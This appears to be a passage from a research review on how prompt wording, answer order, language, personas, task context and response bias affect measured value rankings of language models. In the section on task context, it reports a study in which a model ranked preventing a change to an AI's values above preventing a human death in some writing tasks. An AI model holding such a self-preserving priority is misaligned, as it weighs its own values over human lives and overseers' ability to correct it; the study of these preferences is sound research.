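Changing the prompt undermines a model's stated value ranking only if it changes the order of the values. Most studies of prompt sensitivity don't measure this. They count changed answers or compare models, so they give only indirect evidence about the ranking.

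### Wording

A model computes the probability of each answer from the exact text it receives, so two phrasings with the same meaning can give different probabilities. *Measuring the Machine* reports that models sometimes answered WVS items differently depending on whether "God" was capitalised or "organisation" was spelled with a z. Models also chose "somewhat important" more often than "moderately important", and tended not to choose "rather important", one of the WVS's own options, regardless of its meaning.

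Huang and colleagues had five models each rewrite the PVQ-40 instructions, then tested ten models with all five versions. The scores varied by 9.3% on average (the standard deviation divided by the mean), or about 0.37 points for a value with a mean score of 4. When the same models chose between actions in realistic scenarios, rewording the prompt changed the scores by only 2.5%. However, each model answered thousands of scenario questions, so changes in individual answers were more likely to cancel out.

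Some of the 9.3% may also arise because the prompt versions ask different questions, which a model could sensibly answer differently. One version asks how well each statement fits the model's "personality" or "inclinations", another asks about its reasoning patterns and decision-making tendencies, and a third tells it to answer as if it were an individual reflecting on its internal state.

### The order and labels of the answers

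Models often choose an option because of its position in the list or the letter next to it. A researcher can test the letter's effect by replacing the letters with numbers, and the position's effect by moving each option together with its letter.

Whether an option's label or its position matters more seems to depend on the model. Didenko and colleagues describe a test by Zheng and others in which LLaMA-30B chose A for 34.6% of questions and D for 15.8%, although the correct answers were evenly spread. Removing the letters reduced this kind of imbalance much more than rearranging them did, which suggests that the labels were the main cause. But Du and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B favoured the second option in two-option value scenarios. It kept about 87% of its answers when only the labels changed and 52% of its value choices when the order changed.

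Answer order can have a large effect. *QSTN* (2025) describes earlier work by the same team in which all nine models chose an option more often when it came last instead of first. For Llama-3.1-8B, the increase was more than twentyfold in one comparison, so the model must have chosen that option less than 5% of the time when it came first. Larger models, such as Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were more robust.

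*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the response scale moved average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be a full point on the PVQ. Reversal could also change the ranking of values, because it seems unlikely to shift every item equally. A model that gives one answer a probability of 99% has less room to move than one that splits the probability between two answers. Values whose items get near-certain answers should therefore move less than those in the middle of the model's ranking.

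### Three ways to read an answer

Researchers also have to choose how to extract an answer from the model. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, compared three methods on 206 questions from the seventh wave of the WVS:

- *Token likelihood* takes the probability that the model gives to each answer label, such as "A", as its next output. The probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1 over the valid labels.
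- *Sequence perplexity* uses the whole answer, such as "A. Strongly agree". Perplexity measures how unexpected a piece of text is to the model, averaged over its tokens (words or parts of words). The method takes 1 divided by the perplexity of each answer and rescales the results. If three answers have perplexities of 2, 4 and 4, they get 50%, 25% and 25%.
- *Text generation* lets the model write its answer. Shen and colleagues sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1.0 and counted how often each option came up.

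The study tested open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral, Falcon and Bloomz. Each model received a plain prompt, a prompt that started the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", and a prompt that included a solved question about which animal lives in water. The study also reversed the order of the answer options and replaced their labels. For each change, it measured how often the most probable answer changed (the mismatch rate) and how much the whole probability distribution over the answers shifted (the Jensen-Shannon distance).

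All three methods were sensitive to these edits. Sequence perplexity was the most robust overall. Its distribution moved the least for every model when the prompt style changed, and it had a lower mismatch rate on Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral. Text generation was not consistently more robust than token likelihood to changes in prompt style, although earlier work had suggested it would be. Larger models were more stable with every method. Models that were sensitive to prompt style also tended to be sensitive to the order and labels of the options.

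Some of the advantage of sequence perplexity may come from the arithmetic. Suppose two answers of two tokens each have probabilities of 0.81 and 0.01. Their perplexities are 1.11 and 10, so the method gives them 90% and 10%, whereas rescaling the original probabilities to sum to 100% would give 99% and 1%. Averaging over tokens makes the distribution flatter, and flatter distributions can vary less. But this flattening can't explain the lower mismatch rates, so the method probably has some real advantage too.

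Robustness doesn't make a method valid, so Shen and colleagues also checked whether the answers were related to how models rated actions. They used GPT-4-turbo to write everyday scenarios for each question, with two actions that reflected opposing answers. In one, a spouse suggests moving their elderly parents in, and the character either prepares a room or proposes a nearby assisted living facility. The researchers had each model rate the actions separately, then correlated the ratings with the probability the model had assigned to the matching end of the survey scale.

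The correlations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. With text generation, they reached about 0.4 for two Qwen models, while some smaller models had negative or non-significant correlations. This is weak support for using the survey answers to predict what a model will favour, even after averaging over the prompts and option orders. But a rating of an action is also a noisy answer to a prompt, and noise in either measure lowers the correlation. The study also covered only English, and it covered only open models because the two probability methods need data that many commercial developers don't provide.

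### Fixed options and free text

The number of options affects how stable a model looks. In tests by Du and colleagues, GLM4-9B changed its answer at least once in ten attempts on every PVQ-40 item, but never when choosing between two values in a scenario. With six options, a model can move from 5 to 6, which counts as a changed answer but barely affects the score.

Fixed options can also create a preference that the model wouldn't otherwise express. Didenko and colleagues mention a spot check in which GPT-4 answered six value scenarios in its own words. Five of the answers favoured neither side, whereas a forced choice would have recorded a preference in all six.

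With free text, the order of values can look quite different. These are the average ranks that *STONIC* gives for the questionnaire and for free-text responses to situations:

| Value | Questionnaire | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 1 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 8 |
| Security | 5 | 2 |
| Stimulation | 6 | 6 |
| Achievement | 7 | 4 |
| Tradition | 8 | 7 |
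| Conformity | 9 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 10 |

Spearman's ρ between the two columns is only 0.15, but the columns differ in more than response format. The questionnaire column covers 14 model configurations and the free-text column covers 34. A value also scores in the free-text column only if it comes up in the text, so universalism may rank low there partly because few of the situations called for it.

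### Language

A model can answer a translated questionnaire differently because it learned from different text in that language, or because the translation changed the items. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri tried to separate these causes in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They gave the Political Compass, a test of 62 political statements, to five models in English, Spanish and French. They then repeated the test with new machine translations, which worded 55 of the Spanish items differently from the official version.

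Depending on the axis, four or five of the ten pairs of models swapped places in Spanish or French compared with English, though some of these pairs had nearly equal scores. In the official versions, 13 language effects didn't depend on a few items, and 12 of them held up in the new translations, so translation choices don't explain most of the pattern.

The exception was Mistral Large's shift on the economic axis in Spanish, which caused all four swaps there by moving it from the least left-wing model to the most left-wing. With the machine translation, that shift shrank from 1.72 to 1.19 points and was no longer robust. Adding the machine-translation shifts to the English scores gives five swaps, only three of which match the original four. Language still reorders the models, but which models swap places depends on the translation.

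The order of values within a model seems more stable. Huang and colleagues gave ten models the PVQ-40 in English and in an established Chinese translation. The correlation between a model's two profiles ranged from 0.954 for Seed-1.6 to 0.991 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2. Correlations this high make a major reordering unlikely, though two values with close scores could still swap. Aksoy similarly found large changes in moral foundation scores, but care nearly always ranked first.

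### A test of the order of models

In September 2026, Didenko and colleagues published GYROval, a benchmark of 224 scenarios, and tested 20 models on it, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Russian models. Each scenario offers two defensible courses of action. The score is the share of choices that favour the secular option over the sacred one, or the emancipative option (such as autonomy or equality) over the obedient one. GYROval ranks models on these two axes but does not rank the values within a model.

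The scenarios cover seven topics and put the model in four roles. The emancipative or secular share was 0.573 when a model acted as an agent and 0.797 when it judged someone else's behaviour. The share differed about as much between the highest and lowest topics. Eleven of the models also answered in Russian and at a second temperature.

The order of the models was more stable than the scores. This table gives the average Spearman correlation between the rankings of models under different conditions:

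| What changed | Obedient–emancipative | Sacred–secular |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Topic | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Language | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Temperature | 0.97 | 0.99 |

All of these figures are higher than chance would produce. Those for role and topic are low partly because each role and topic has its own scenarios. Didenko and colleagues estimate that the correlations would be only about 0.80 and 0.56 even if role had no effect on the order. A new role or topic is also a bigger change than a new wording, since a model might reasonably be more cautious when acting than when judging.

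Claude Sonnet 4.5 was first or second in every role on both axes, but some models in the middle moved nine places or more. T-lite, a Russian model, went from 19th to 4th on the emancipative axis. The benchmark can therefore identify models near the extremes, but a difference between 8th and 12th place means little.

The design may also make the models' ranking look more stable than it is. Didenko and colleagues used one prompt template and one answer order. In 129 of the 141 scenarios where they could identify the emancipative or secular option automatically, it came second. A model that preferred second options would therefore score high in every role and language, and its rank would be stable because of the answer order. They report that a pilot found no substantial order effects, but its sample size and results were not recorded.

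Didenko and colleagues found a much smaller effect of language with GYROval than in their 2025 study, which used short questions about Hofstede's cultural dimensions. In that study, switching languages often changed the answers more than switching models did. They attribute the difference mainly to GYROval's more detailed scenarios, but the two studies also covered different values and models.

### Are models consistent?

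In 2024, language models seemed to answer questions about values mostly consistently. For *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) wrote more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics with GPT-4's help, and tested models including Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o. They compared answers across paraphrases, related questions, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and four languages. The models were about as consistent as 165 human participants or more so, though they were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones.

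Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, reached a more negative conclusion in July 2026. They tested Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on questions with correct answers and on belief-style questions, including WVS items. Their consistency score is the share of prompt versions that produce the most common answer. It averaged 0.849 for objective questions and 0.787 for belief-style ones:

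| Edit | Objective | Belief-style |
|---|---|---|
| Answer order | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Format (spacing, separators, capitals) | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Answer labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instructions | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

The figures for answer order are surprisingly low. The most common answer must be at least as frequent as the correct one, so 0.485 implies that the models got fewer than half of the objective questions right after shuffling. That would be poor for instruction-tuned models on tests that include school science. Kamal and colleagues say that they converted substituted labels back to the originals, but for shuffled options they mention only keeping track of the correct answer. If they compared the letters instead of the answers' content, a model that always chose the same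 content would look inconsistent. Without answer order, the averages are 0.91 for objective questions and 0.86 for belief-style questions, so belief-style questions are still less stable, but not by much.

The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. On paraphrases alone, Kamal and colleagues found a consistency of 0.888 for belief-style questions, which fits Moore and colleagues' description of models as relatively consistent. Much of the disagreement arises because Kamal and colleagues also changed the layout of the answers. Model size may explain some of the rest. Moore and colleagues used models with at least 34 billion parameters, apart from GPT-4o, whose size is unknown, while Kamal and colleagues name only the model families.

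The measures also differ. Moore and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares distributions of answers, while Kamal and colleagues counted changed answers. These can give opposite verdicts on a question with two options:

| Probability of "yes" before and after | Most likely answer | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 → 0.45 | Changes | 0.007 |
| 0.90 → 0.60 | Stays the same | 0.09 |

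The divergence is more than ten times larger in the row where the answer stays the same. A model that is nearly undecided on many questions can therefore look consistent when measured by divergence, even though its answers often change.

The same answers can look sensitive to wording or fairly stable, depending on how agreement is counted. *The Generation Gap* (2024) reports that eight prompts produced inconsistent answers to 56.3% of World Values Survey questions, but that at least six of the eight agreed on 68.1% of questions. Occasional disagreement matters more to someone who wants one predictable answer from a chatbot than to a researcher who averages over many items.

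### What researchers can do about it

The simplest remedy is to reverse the answer order in half of the runs, as *Beyond Marginal Distributions* did. If a preference for later options raises a score from 0.60 to 0.70 in one order and lowers it to 0.50 in the other, the average is still 0.60. Rating-scale options should be reversed but not shuffled, because a scale that runs 3, 6, 1, 5 would add confusion unrelated to position.

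Averaging the two orders can hide the fact that a model is choosing answers by their position. A model that always picks the last option on the PVQ gives every item a 6 in one order and a 1 in the other. It averages 3.5 on every value, so it looks like a moderate respondent with no strong priorities. Researchers should therefore report how often reversing the order changed the answer. Reversing the scale won't catch a model that agrees with every statement regardless of content.

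Averaging over paraphrases deals with wording in the same way. Huang and colleagues used five versions, and *Measuring the Machine* used 6 to 20 per item. If scores vary between prompts with standard deviation p and between runs of the same prompt with standard deviation s, the standard error with K prompts and n runs of each is

√(p²/K + s²/(Kn)).

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.4 between prompts (p) and 0.5 between runs of the same prompt (s). A hundred runs of one prompt give a standard error of 0.40, while ten runs of each of ten prompts give 0.14 for the same number of requests.

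This only works if the prompts are interchangeable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires them to measure the same thing and keep the same answer format. The versions that asked about a model's "personality" and its "reasoning patterns" arguably don't meet this requirement. Paraphrasing also makes it harder to compare a model with people who answered the original wording, and it can add noise. When Nguyen and Ahmad restored the original wording of their least stable item, its noise-to-signal ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

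Averaging over more paraphrases can't remove the effect of a choice that stays the same in every run, such as the temperature or the method of extracting answers. *Hidden Measurement Error* recommends repeating the study with other settings or reporting how much the result depends on the settings.

The range of ranks each value receives across prompts is the most useful thing to report about a stated value ranking. Suppose security ranks third under five prompts and seventh under another five. Its average rank is 5, although it never ranked fifth. "Third to seventh, depending on the wording" is more accurate, and readers can see from it that security doesn't reliably rank ahead of whichever value came sixth.

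## Persona and conversation dependence

Kovač and colleagues distinguish wanted from unwanted change in a model's answers. Rewording a prompt is meant to keep both the question and the respondent the same, but telling a model to answer as Gandalf changes the respondent, so the researcher wants a different ranking of values. A change in ranking after a conversation about chess is unwanted, because chess has nothing to do with how much tradition matters.

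Whether a model's values should change with its persona depends on the purpose. A researcher simulating a population needs the values to match the persona, but a developer worried about misuse might prefer an assistant whose values stay the same whatever character the user assigns.

### The unprompted assistant

A chat model given no persona prompt still answers in a default persona, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant, because the chat format marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant.

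Kovač and colleagues found that, without a persona prompt, the order of values was more stable in every chat-tuned model they tested than in its base version. For the largest LLaMA-2 model, the stability of this order (ipsative stability) was 0.17 before chat training and 0.47 after it.

The default persona may also explain some odd answers. Rozen and colleagues report that the March 2023 version of GPT-4, when given no persona, ranked obeying rules first of 19 values and caring for close others 18th. People rank obeying rules 16th and caring for close others first. Rozen and colleagues suspect that the model's rankings are artifacts of the training data, but they make some sense for an assistant, which follows rules and has none of the "people he/she is close to" mentioned in one item on caring.

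### Values after an unrelated conversation

Kovač and colleagues published the founding study of this problem in 2024. They tested 21 models from the LLaMA-2, Mistral, Mixtral, Phi, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families, all long superseded.

A second copy of each model played a human user. It opened with one of five fixed messages: a request for a joke, an invitation to write a poem together, a question about the Battle of Hastings, a sentence to check for grammar, or the chess move "1. e4". The two copies exchanged three more messages, and the user's next message was an item from the PVQ-40. The researchers scored the ten values after each topic, correlated the results for every pair of topics and averaged the correlations.

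They did this without a persona, with 60 characters from Tolkien's books and with 50 real people, such as Marilyn Monroe and Nelson Mandela. These are the results for the two models that were most stable without a persona, leaving out a compressed copy of Mixtral:

| Model | Ipsative stability, no persona | Rank-order stability, fictional characters | Rank-order stability, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
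| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

In two studies of people, rank-order stability was 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28, higher than for any model playing personas. Ipsative stability was 0.66 and 0.59, lower than for the best models without a persona.

The comparison with people favours the models, because growing up should change a person's values more than a conversation about grammar changes a model's. Characters as different as Sauron and Frodo should also be easy to rank consistently. The low rank-order figures therefore show a weakness in these models, but Mixtral's 0.84 doesn't show that its values are as stable as a person's. Some of the instability may come from random differences in wording between conversations rather than from their topics. Comparing pairs of conversations on the same topic would separate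 the two effects.

Kovač and colleagues found that longer conversations made personas less distinct when Mixtral played the Tolkien characters, in a test that used a single random seed. Rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to about 0.15 after 43. Ipsative stability stayed high, meaning that each character kept a steady order of values, but the characters had drifted towards the same neutral profile.

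This drift could account for the whole drop. If scores consist of real differences between characters plus random noise, the expected correlation between two conversations is

r = (variance between characters) / (variance between characters + noise variance).

The value of r can fall without the answers becoming noisier if the characters' scores move closer together. At r = 0.42, the variance between characters is 0.72 times the noise variance. Halving the spread of the characters' scores divides their variance by four, to 0.18 times the noise variance, and lowers r to 0.15.

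Kovač and colleagues also checked whether the scores predicted behaviour. Each Tolkien character chose how many of ten coins to give to beggars of various fictional races. For the more stable models, characters who scored higher on benevolence and universalism gave more, and those who scored higher on power and achievement gave less. But the correlations were weak, below 0.3 even for benevolence in Mixtral.

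Unstable measurements limit how high such a correlation can go. Mixtral's rank-order stability was 0.43 on the questionnaire and 0.31 on donations. If the instability were purely random noise, even a perfect underlying relationship would produce a correlation of only about √(0.43 × 0.31) = 0.37. The questionnaire predicted a given character's donations poorly, but the underlying relationship may have been stronger than the observed correlation.

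### Newer models hold their roles better

The *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, run by the same research group (Flowers Team), extends the test to models released up to about spring 2025. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ-32B all reach a rank-order stability of about 0.81. Mixtral scores only 0.28 on the leaderboard, so the higher scores don't come from an easier test.

The test has probably become harder. The Flowers Team now gives each of 50 personas its own topic and adds contexts of up to 6,000 tokens built from Reddit posts. In some conversations, the other speaker also plays a persona. Recent models do not always score well. Llama 4 Scout reaches 0.50 and Phi-4 only 0.10. The 2024 finding that models playing personas are less stable than people no longer holds for the best models, but the warning about untested models still applies.

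A persona can also remain stable while misrepresenting the values it was assigned. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated people value profiles from the World Values Survey and followed them through repeated conversations. By its strict criterion, only 1.9% of GPT-4o's personas drifted. But models often failed to preserve moderate profiles, and many of these personas shifted from their assigned profiles towards traditional and survival values. The drift figure may be somewhat low because it compares a persona's first two conversations with its whole history, including those two.

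The effect of an instruction lasts longer in some models than in others. *Model vs. User* (2026) examined conversations in which a system prompt steered the assistant towards one side of a trade-off between self-direction and security. Qwen's score for expressing the assigned side started at 2.10, dropped to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn, and stayed there. Llama-70B's score declined more gradually, from 1.13 to 0.40 over ten turns, while Llama-8B's stayed between 0.55 and 0.83. A questionnaire given at the start would have made Qwen look like the model most strongly affected by the instruction.

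### Human-like answers on request

A stable order is one sign of coherence. Another is that respondents who prize one value also prize its neighbours on Schwartz's circle. Rozen and colleagues tested this in an ICLR 2025 paper with GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models. Each model completed the PVQ-RR 300 times under each of five prompts, at two temperatures.

The basic prompt contained only the questionnaire instructions. The other four told the model to answer as someone with a particular name, as someone of a given age, gender, occupation and hobby, as a character it had invented earlier, or as a person who holds a stated value. Rozen and colleagues call the last prompt the value anchor. One anchor was "obeying all rules and laws".

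For each prompt, they calculated the correlation between every pair of values across the 300 runs. They then placed the 19 values on a plane so that strongly correlated values were close together, a technique called multidimensional scaling. Human data produce a rough circle. The researchers rotated and shifted each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, then added up the squared distances between matching values. These are the totals at temperature 0.7, where 0 would be a perfect match:

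| Model | Basic | Value anchor | Demographic | Invented character | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

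The value anchor prompt gave a good match for every model, while the basic prompt gave a poor one. Other prompts sometimes did about as well as the anchor, as names did for Gemma 2 9B. The pattern doesn't seem to come from putting all 57 items in one prompt, since the Llama models gave similar results when given the items one at a time.

### A value system or knowledge of the theory?

The poor result under the basic prompt is weaker evidence of incoherence than it looks. The circle of values in human data comes from differences between people, but 300 runs under one prompt differ by little more than sampling noise. A person with perfectly coherent values who took the questionnaire 300 times might not produce the circle either. Cronbach's alpha has the same limitation, since it also depends on differences between respondents.

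The good result with the value anchor partly follows from the design. Rozen and colleagues found that the anchored value scored highest and that other values scored lower the farther they were from it on the circle. For every model except Gemma 2 9B, the scores followed a sine curve. If a value's score is the cosine of its angle from the anchor, and the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, then the correlation between any two values across all the anchors is the cosine of the angle between them. That correlation is about 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites, so plotting the correlations gives a circle.

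The researchers spread the anchors evenly, but the decline with distance came from the models. For example, when prompted to answer as someone who obeys all rules, the models scored stimulation low, although the prompt didn't mention it. Rozen and colleagues conclude that the models have an implicit understanding of how human values relate to each other.

That seems right, but a model can understand how values fit together without having them. A good novelist could fill in the questionnaire coherently for both a monk and a gambler. Models could have learned the pattern from ordinary descriptions of people, or from the many papers that explain Schwartz's circle and print items from his questionnaires. Because the anchors came from a different questionnaire, the models can't simply have matched identical sentences, but they could still have drawn on knowledge of the theory.

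The study shows that models can play many people, each with coherent values. This is useful for simulating survey samples, but it makes it harder to treat any one profile as the model's own. Results of this kind also cannot show that a single model has a value system of its own, because measuring correlations between values requires a population of respondents.

Even when a model's personas are stable, its answers may fit the theory only loosely. The Flowers Team reports a comparative fit index, which measures how well the answers match the expected grouping of items into values. Qwen2.5-VL-72B comes closest to the usual threshold of 0.90 for acceptable fit, at 0.845. Llama 3.3 70B is almost as stable but reaches only 0.707.

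### How far a persona moves the ranking

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) measured two kinds of variation. They gave the 30-item MFQ to 15 models under 100 persona descriptions, asking each question ten times at a temperature of 0.1.

- *Moral robustness* is about repetition under one persona. For each persona and question, take the standard deviation of the ten ratings. Average these over all personas and questions, and divide 1 by the result.
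- *Moral susceptibility* is about differences between personas. For each question, find every persona's mean rating and take the standard deviation of those means. Then average over the questions.

Robustness ranged from 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This 33-fold gap corresponds to a difference of only about 0.3 rating points in average standard deviation. DeepSeek V3's average was 0.31, roughly what results when one answer in every set of ten is off by a point. Claude's was 0.009, as if only about one set in 34 contained such an answer. Both standard deviations are small compared with the effect of changing the persona, since susceptibility ranged from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

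Across models, robustness within a role was almost uncorrelated with how much answers changed between roles (r = −0.03). A model can repeat itself almost perfectly within every role and still change a lot between roles, as Claude did. Robustness here covers only sampling noise. Costa and colleagues did not put unrelated conversations before the questions, so their figures don't show how well Claude would keep a role after a long chat.

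Model family explained about 96% of the variation in robustness (on a log scale). Costa and colleagues attribute this to post-training, which is plausible, but models in a family often share training data and architecture as well.

Susceptibility measures changes in scores, not in order. Here are the average scores across models with no persona and with two of the personas that caused especially large shifts:

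| Foundation | No persona | Persona 25 | Persona 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 4.41 | 3.61 | 3.51 |
| Care | 4.11 | 4.20 | 2.91 |
| Authority | 2.55 | 4.58 | 1.64 |
| Loyalty | 2.53 | 3.96 | 1.63 |
| Purity | 1.95 | 4.40 | 1.02 |

Persona 86 lowers every score by about a point but doesn't change their order. Persona 25 moves authority and purity to the top and fairness to the bottom, so its ranking has a ρ of −0.5 with the default ranking.

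An earlier study seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) tested seven models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, with 200 personas that randomly combined age, religion, occupation, country and other attributes. The order of values with these personas correlated at 0.90 to 0.98 with the order without a persona. They describe this as inertia, a default orientation that persona prompts don't override.

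Much of the conflict comes from averaging. The persona ranking averaged over 200 random personas, so those that raised a value and those that lowered it could cancel out. In a further analysis of three models, average tradition scores ranged from 2.48 for non-religious personas to 4.32 for Orthodox Christian ones. Religion had only a small effect on universalism, and sex had almost no effect on any value.

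Personas also differ in how much they specify about values. A character such as Sauron, or a persona with an explicitly stated value like those used by Hyland and colleagues, specifies much more than a demographic profile. When given only a demographic profile, the model seems to fill in the rest with its default priorities.

Larger models may follow personas and other instructions more closely. Tang and colleagues tried direct instructions, rubrics, examples, scenarios, persuasion and personas on eight models from three families. They found that large models' value rankings were much easier to change than those of small models, and that scenarios were the most effective method. Yet larger models' answers are usually more stable when only the wording or answer order changes. Larger models may respond more to a prompt's meaning and less to its form. If so, a ranking that changes easily under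 instructions does not show that the questionnaire is unreliable.

### The task as context

In ordinary use, a model is doing a job for someone, a context that falls between a persona and an unrelated chat. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4, choose one option from each pair as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. In a neutral condition, the models were given only the question.

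In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature. A researcher who had checked only paraphrases would have thought the preferences were fairly robust.

The second experiment covered 50 outcomes, including saving lives, receiving money and preventing the model's own shutdown. The rankings of all 50 had an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But for the average model, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks. Nuclear war ranks near the bottom in nearly any task, and easy comparisons like this keep the overall correlation high even when closer ones change.

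Some of the close comparisons involve human lives. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other three conditions.

Trhlik and colleagues also estimated exchange rates, meaning how much of one outcome is worth a unit of another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five conditions was 2.47 times the lowest. Rates typically differed between two conditions by a factor of 1.55. Some pairs shifted much more, but those shifts deserve less weight because ratios become unstable when an outcome's estimated value is close to zero.

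It is debatable whether these changes are unwanted. Trhlik and colleagues argue that a task, unlike a persona, doesn't tell the model who to be. But the vlog script task requires the model to write in the first person as the user, and a model writing a Reddit post may choose what a typical poster would choose. The changes could come from following the genre well rather than from unstable preferences.

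The neutral prompt isn't a neutral baseline. In the experiment with 50 outcomes, only the Reddit post differed more from the other conditions. Under the neutral prompt, the models' reasoning was formal and heavily hedged, much like a school essay. A questionnaire in an empty conversation is likewise one context among many, and an unusual one for a chatbot used mostly for drafting emails and fixing code.

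### What a ranking has to name

Readers can interpret a stated value ranking only if the paper gives the exact model version, the system prompt, the persona and any text that came before the questions, even if the last three are "none". Without these details, "Claude values benevolence most" is incomplete, like a boiling point given without the air pressure. When a researcher uses a commercial chat website, the system prompt may be hidden, in which case the ranking describes only that product on that date.

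Descriptions of the preceding context should include the number of turns as well as the topic, given how quickly Qwen's assigned value faded. If the ranking is meant to describe the model in everyday use, one conversation with no earlier messages is too small a sample. Repeating the questionnaire after several kinds of conversation and reporting the range of ranks for each value would show which priorities last beyond the first message.

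## Response bias: whether answers follow the content of the items

A model's answers can be stable without depending on the content of the items. For example, a model might favour the high end of the scale regardless of the wording or the preceding conversation. Psychologists call such a tendency a response bias, and two kinds matter most for value questionnaires.

*Acquiescence* is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for its size in people. *Social desirability* is a tendency to choose answers that make a good impression. An acquiescent respondent might agree both that they are kind and that they are selfish, while one who wants to look good would agree only with the first.

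Reverse-keyed items, where agreement counts against the trait, can expose acquiescence. A neuroticism scale might include "I worry about things" and the reverse-keyed "I keep my cool". An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second. Someone who agrees strongly with both probably isn't responding to the content. These items don't help detect social desirability bias, because someone pretending to be calm answers them just as a calm person would.

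### Separating trait from bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe the answer of respondent i to item j as

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij.

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i is the respondent's trait, b_i is the respondent's bias and ε_ij is noise. The key k_j is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias is the same for every item, and is positive if the respondent tends to agree and negative if they tend to disagree.

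Suppose a respondent has a trait level of 4 and a bias of +0.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, whose midpoint is 3. Ignoring noise, they answer 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 to forward items and 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 to reverse-keyed ones. Half the difference between these answers is 1, the trait level's distance from the midpoint. Their average is 3.5, which is above the midpoint by the amount of the bias. With forward items alone, the researcher would see only the 4.5, which could equally come from a trait level of 3 and a bias of +1.5.

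The same reasoning works for a group. A respondent's average answers to forward and reverse-keyed items are F = θ + b and R = 2m − θ + b. If trait and bias are independent, then across respondents

Cov(F, R) = Cov(θ + b, −θ + b) = Var(b) − Var(θ).

The correlation ρ between F and R is therefore negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. With enough items to make noise negligible, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation between respondents.

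### Bias in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 chat models 29 instruments: the five scales of a 300-item personality inventory, and 24 questionnaires and tasks about risk. Forty-six of the models were open-weight, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini tested in April and May 2026. In the main condition, the models received each item in a separate conversation and always gave their most probable answer. The human comparison data came from 20,993 people for personality and 1,507 for risk.

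On the five personality scales, the correlation between forward and reverse averages ranged from +0.61 to +0.81 in models and from −0.69 to −0.82 in people. By the formula above, bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models but only 9–16% of the variation between people. Five of the models gave the same answer to every personality item, but the correlations were still +0.55 to +0.74 without them. Dropping the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation also made little difference, so the models' trouble with words like "not" doesn't explain the result.

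Across all 29 instruments, the models' answers looked less internally consistent the more reverse-keyed items an instrument had (r = −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people). Cronbach's alpha was 0.85 to 0.96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, and around zero or negative on balanced ones. A high alpha on a questionnaire without reverse-keyed items is therefore weak evidence that the models in a group differ from each other in the trait.

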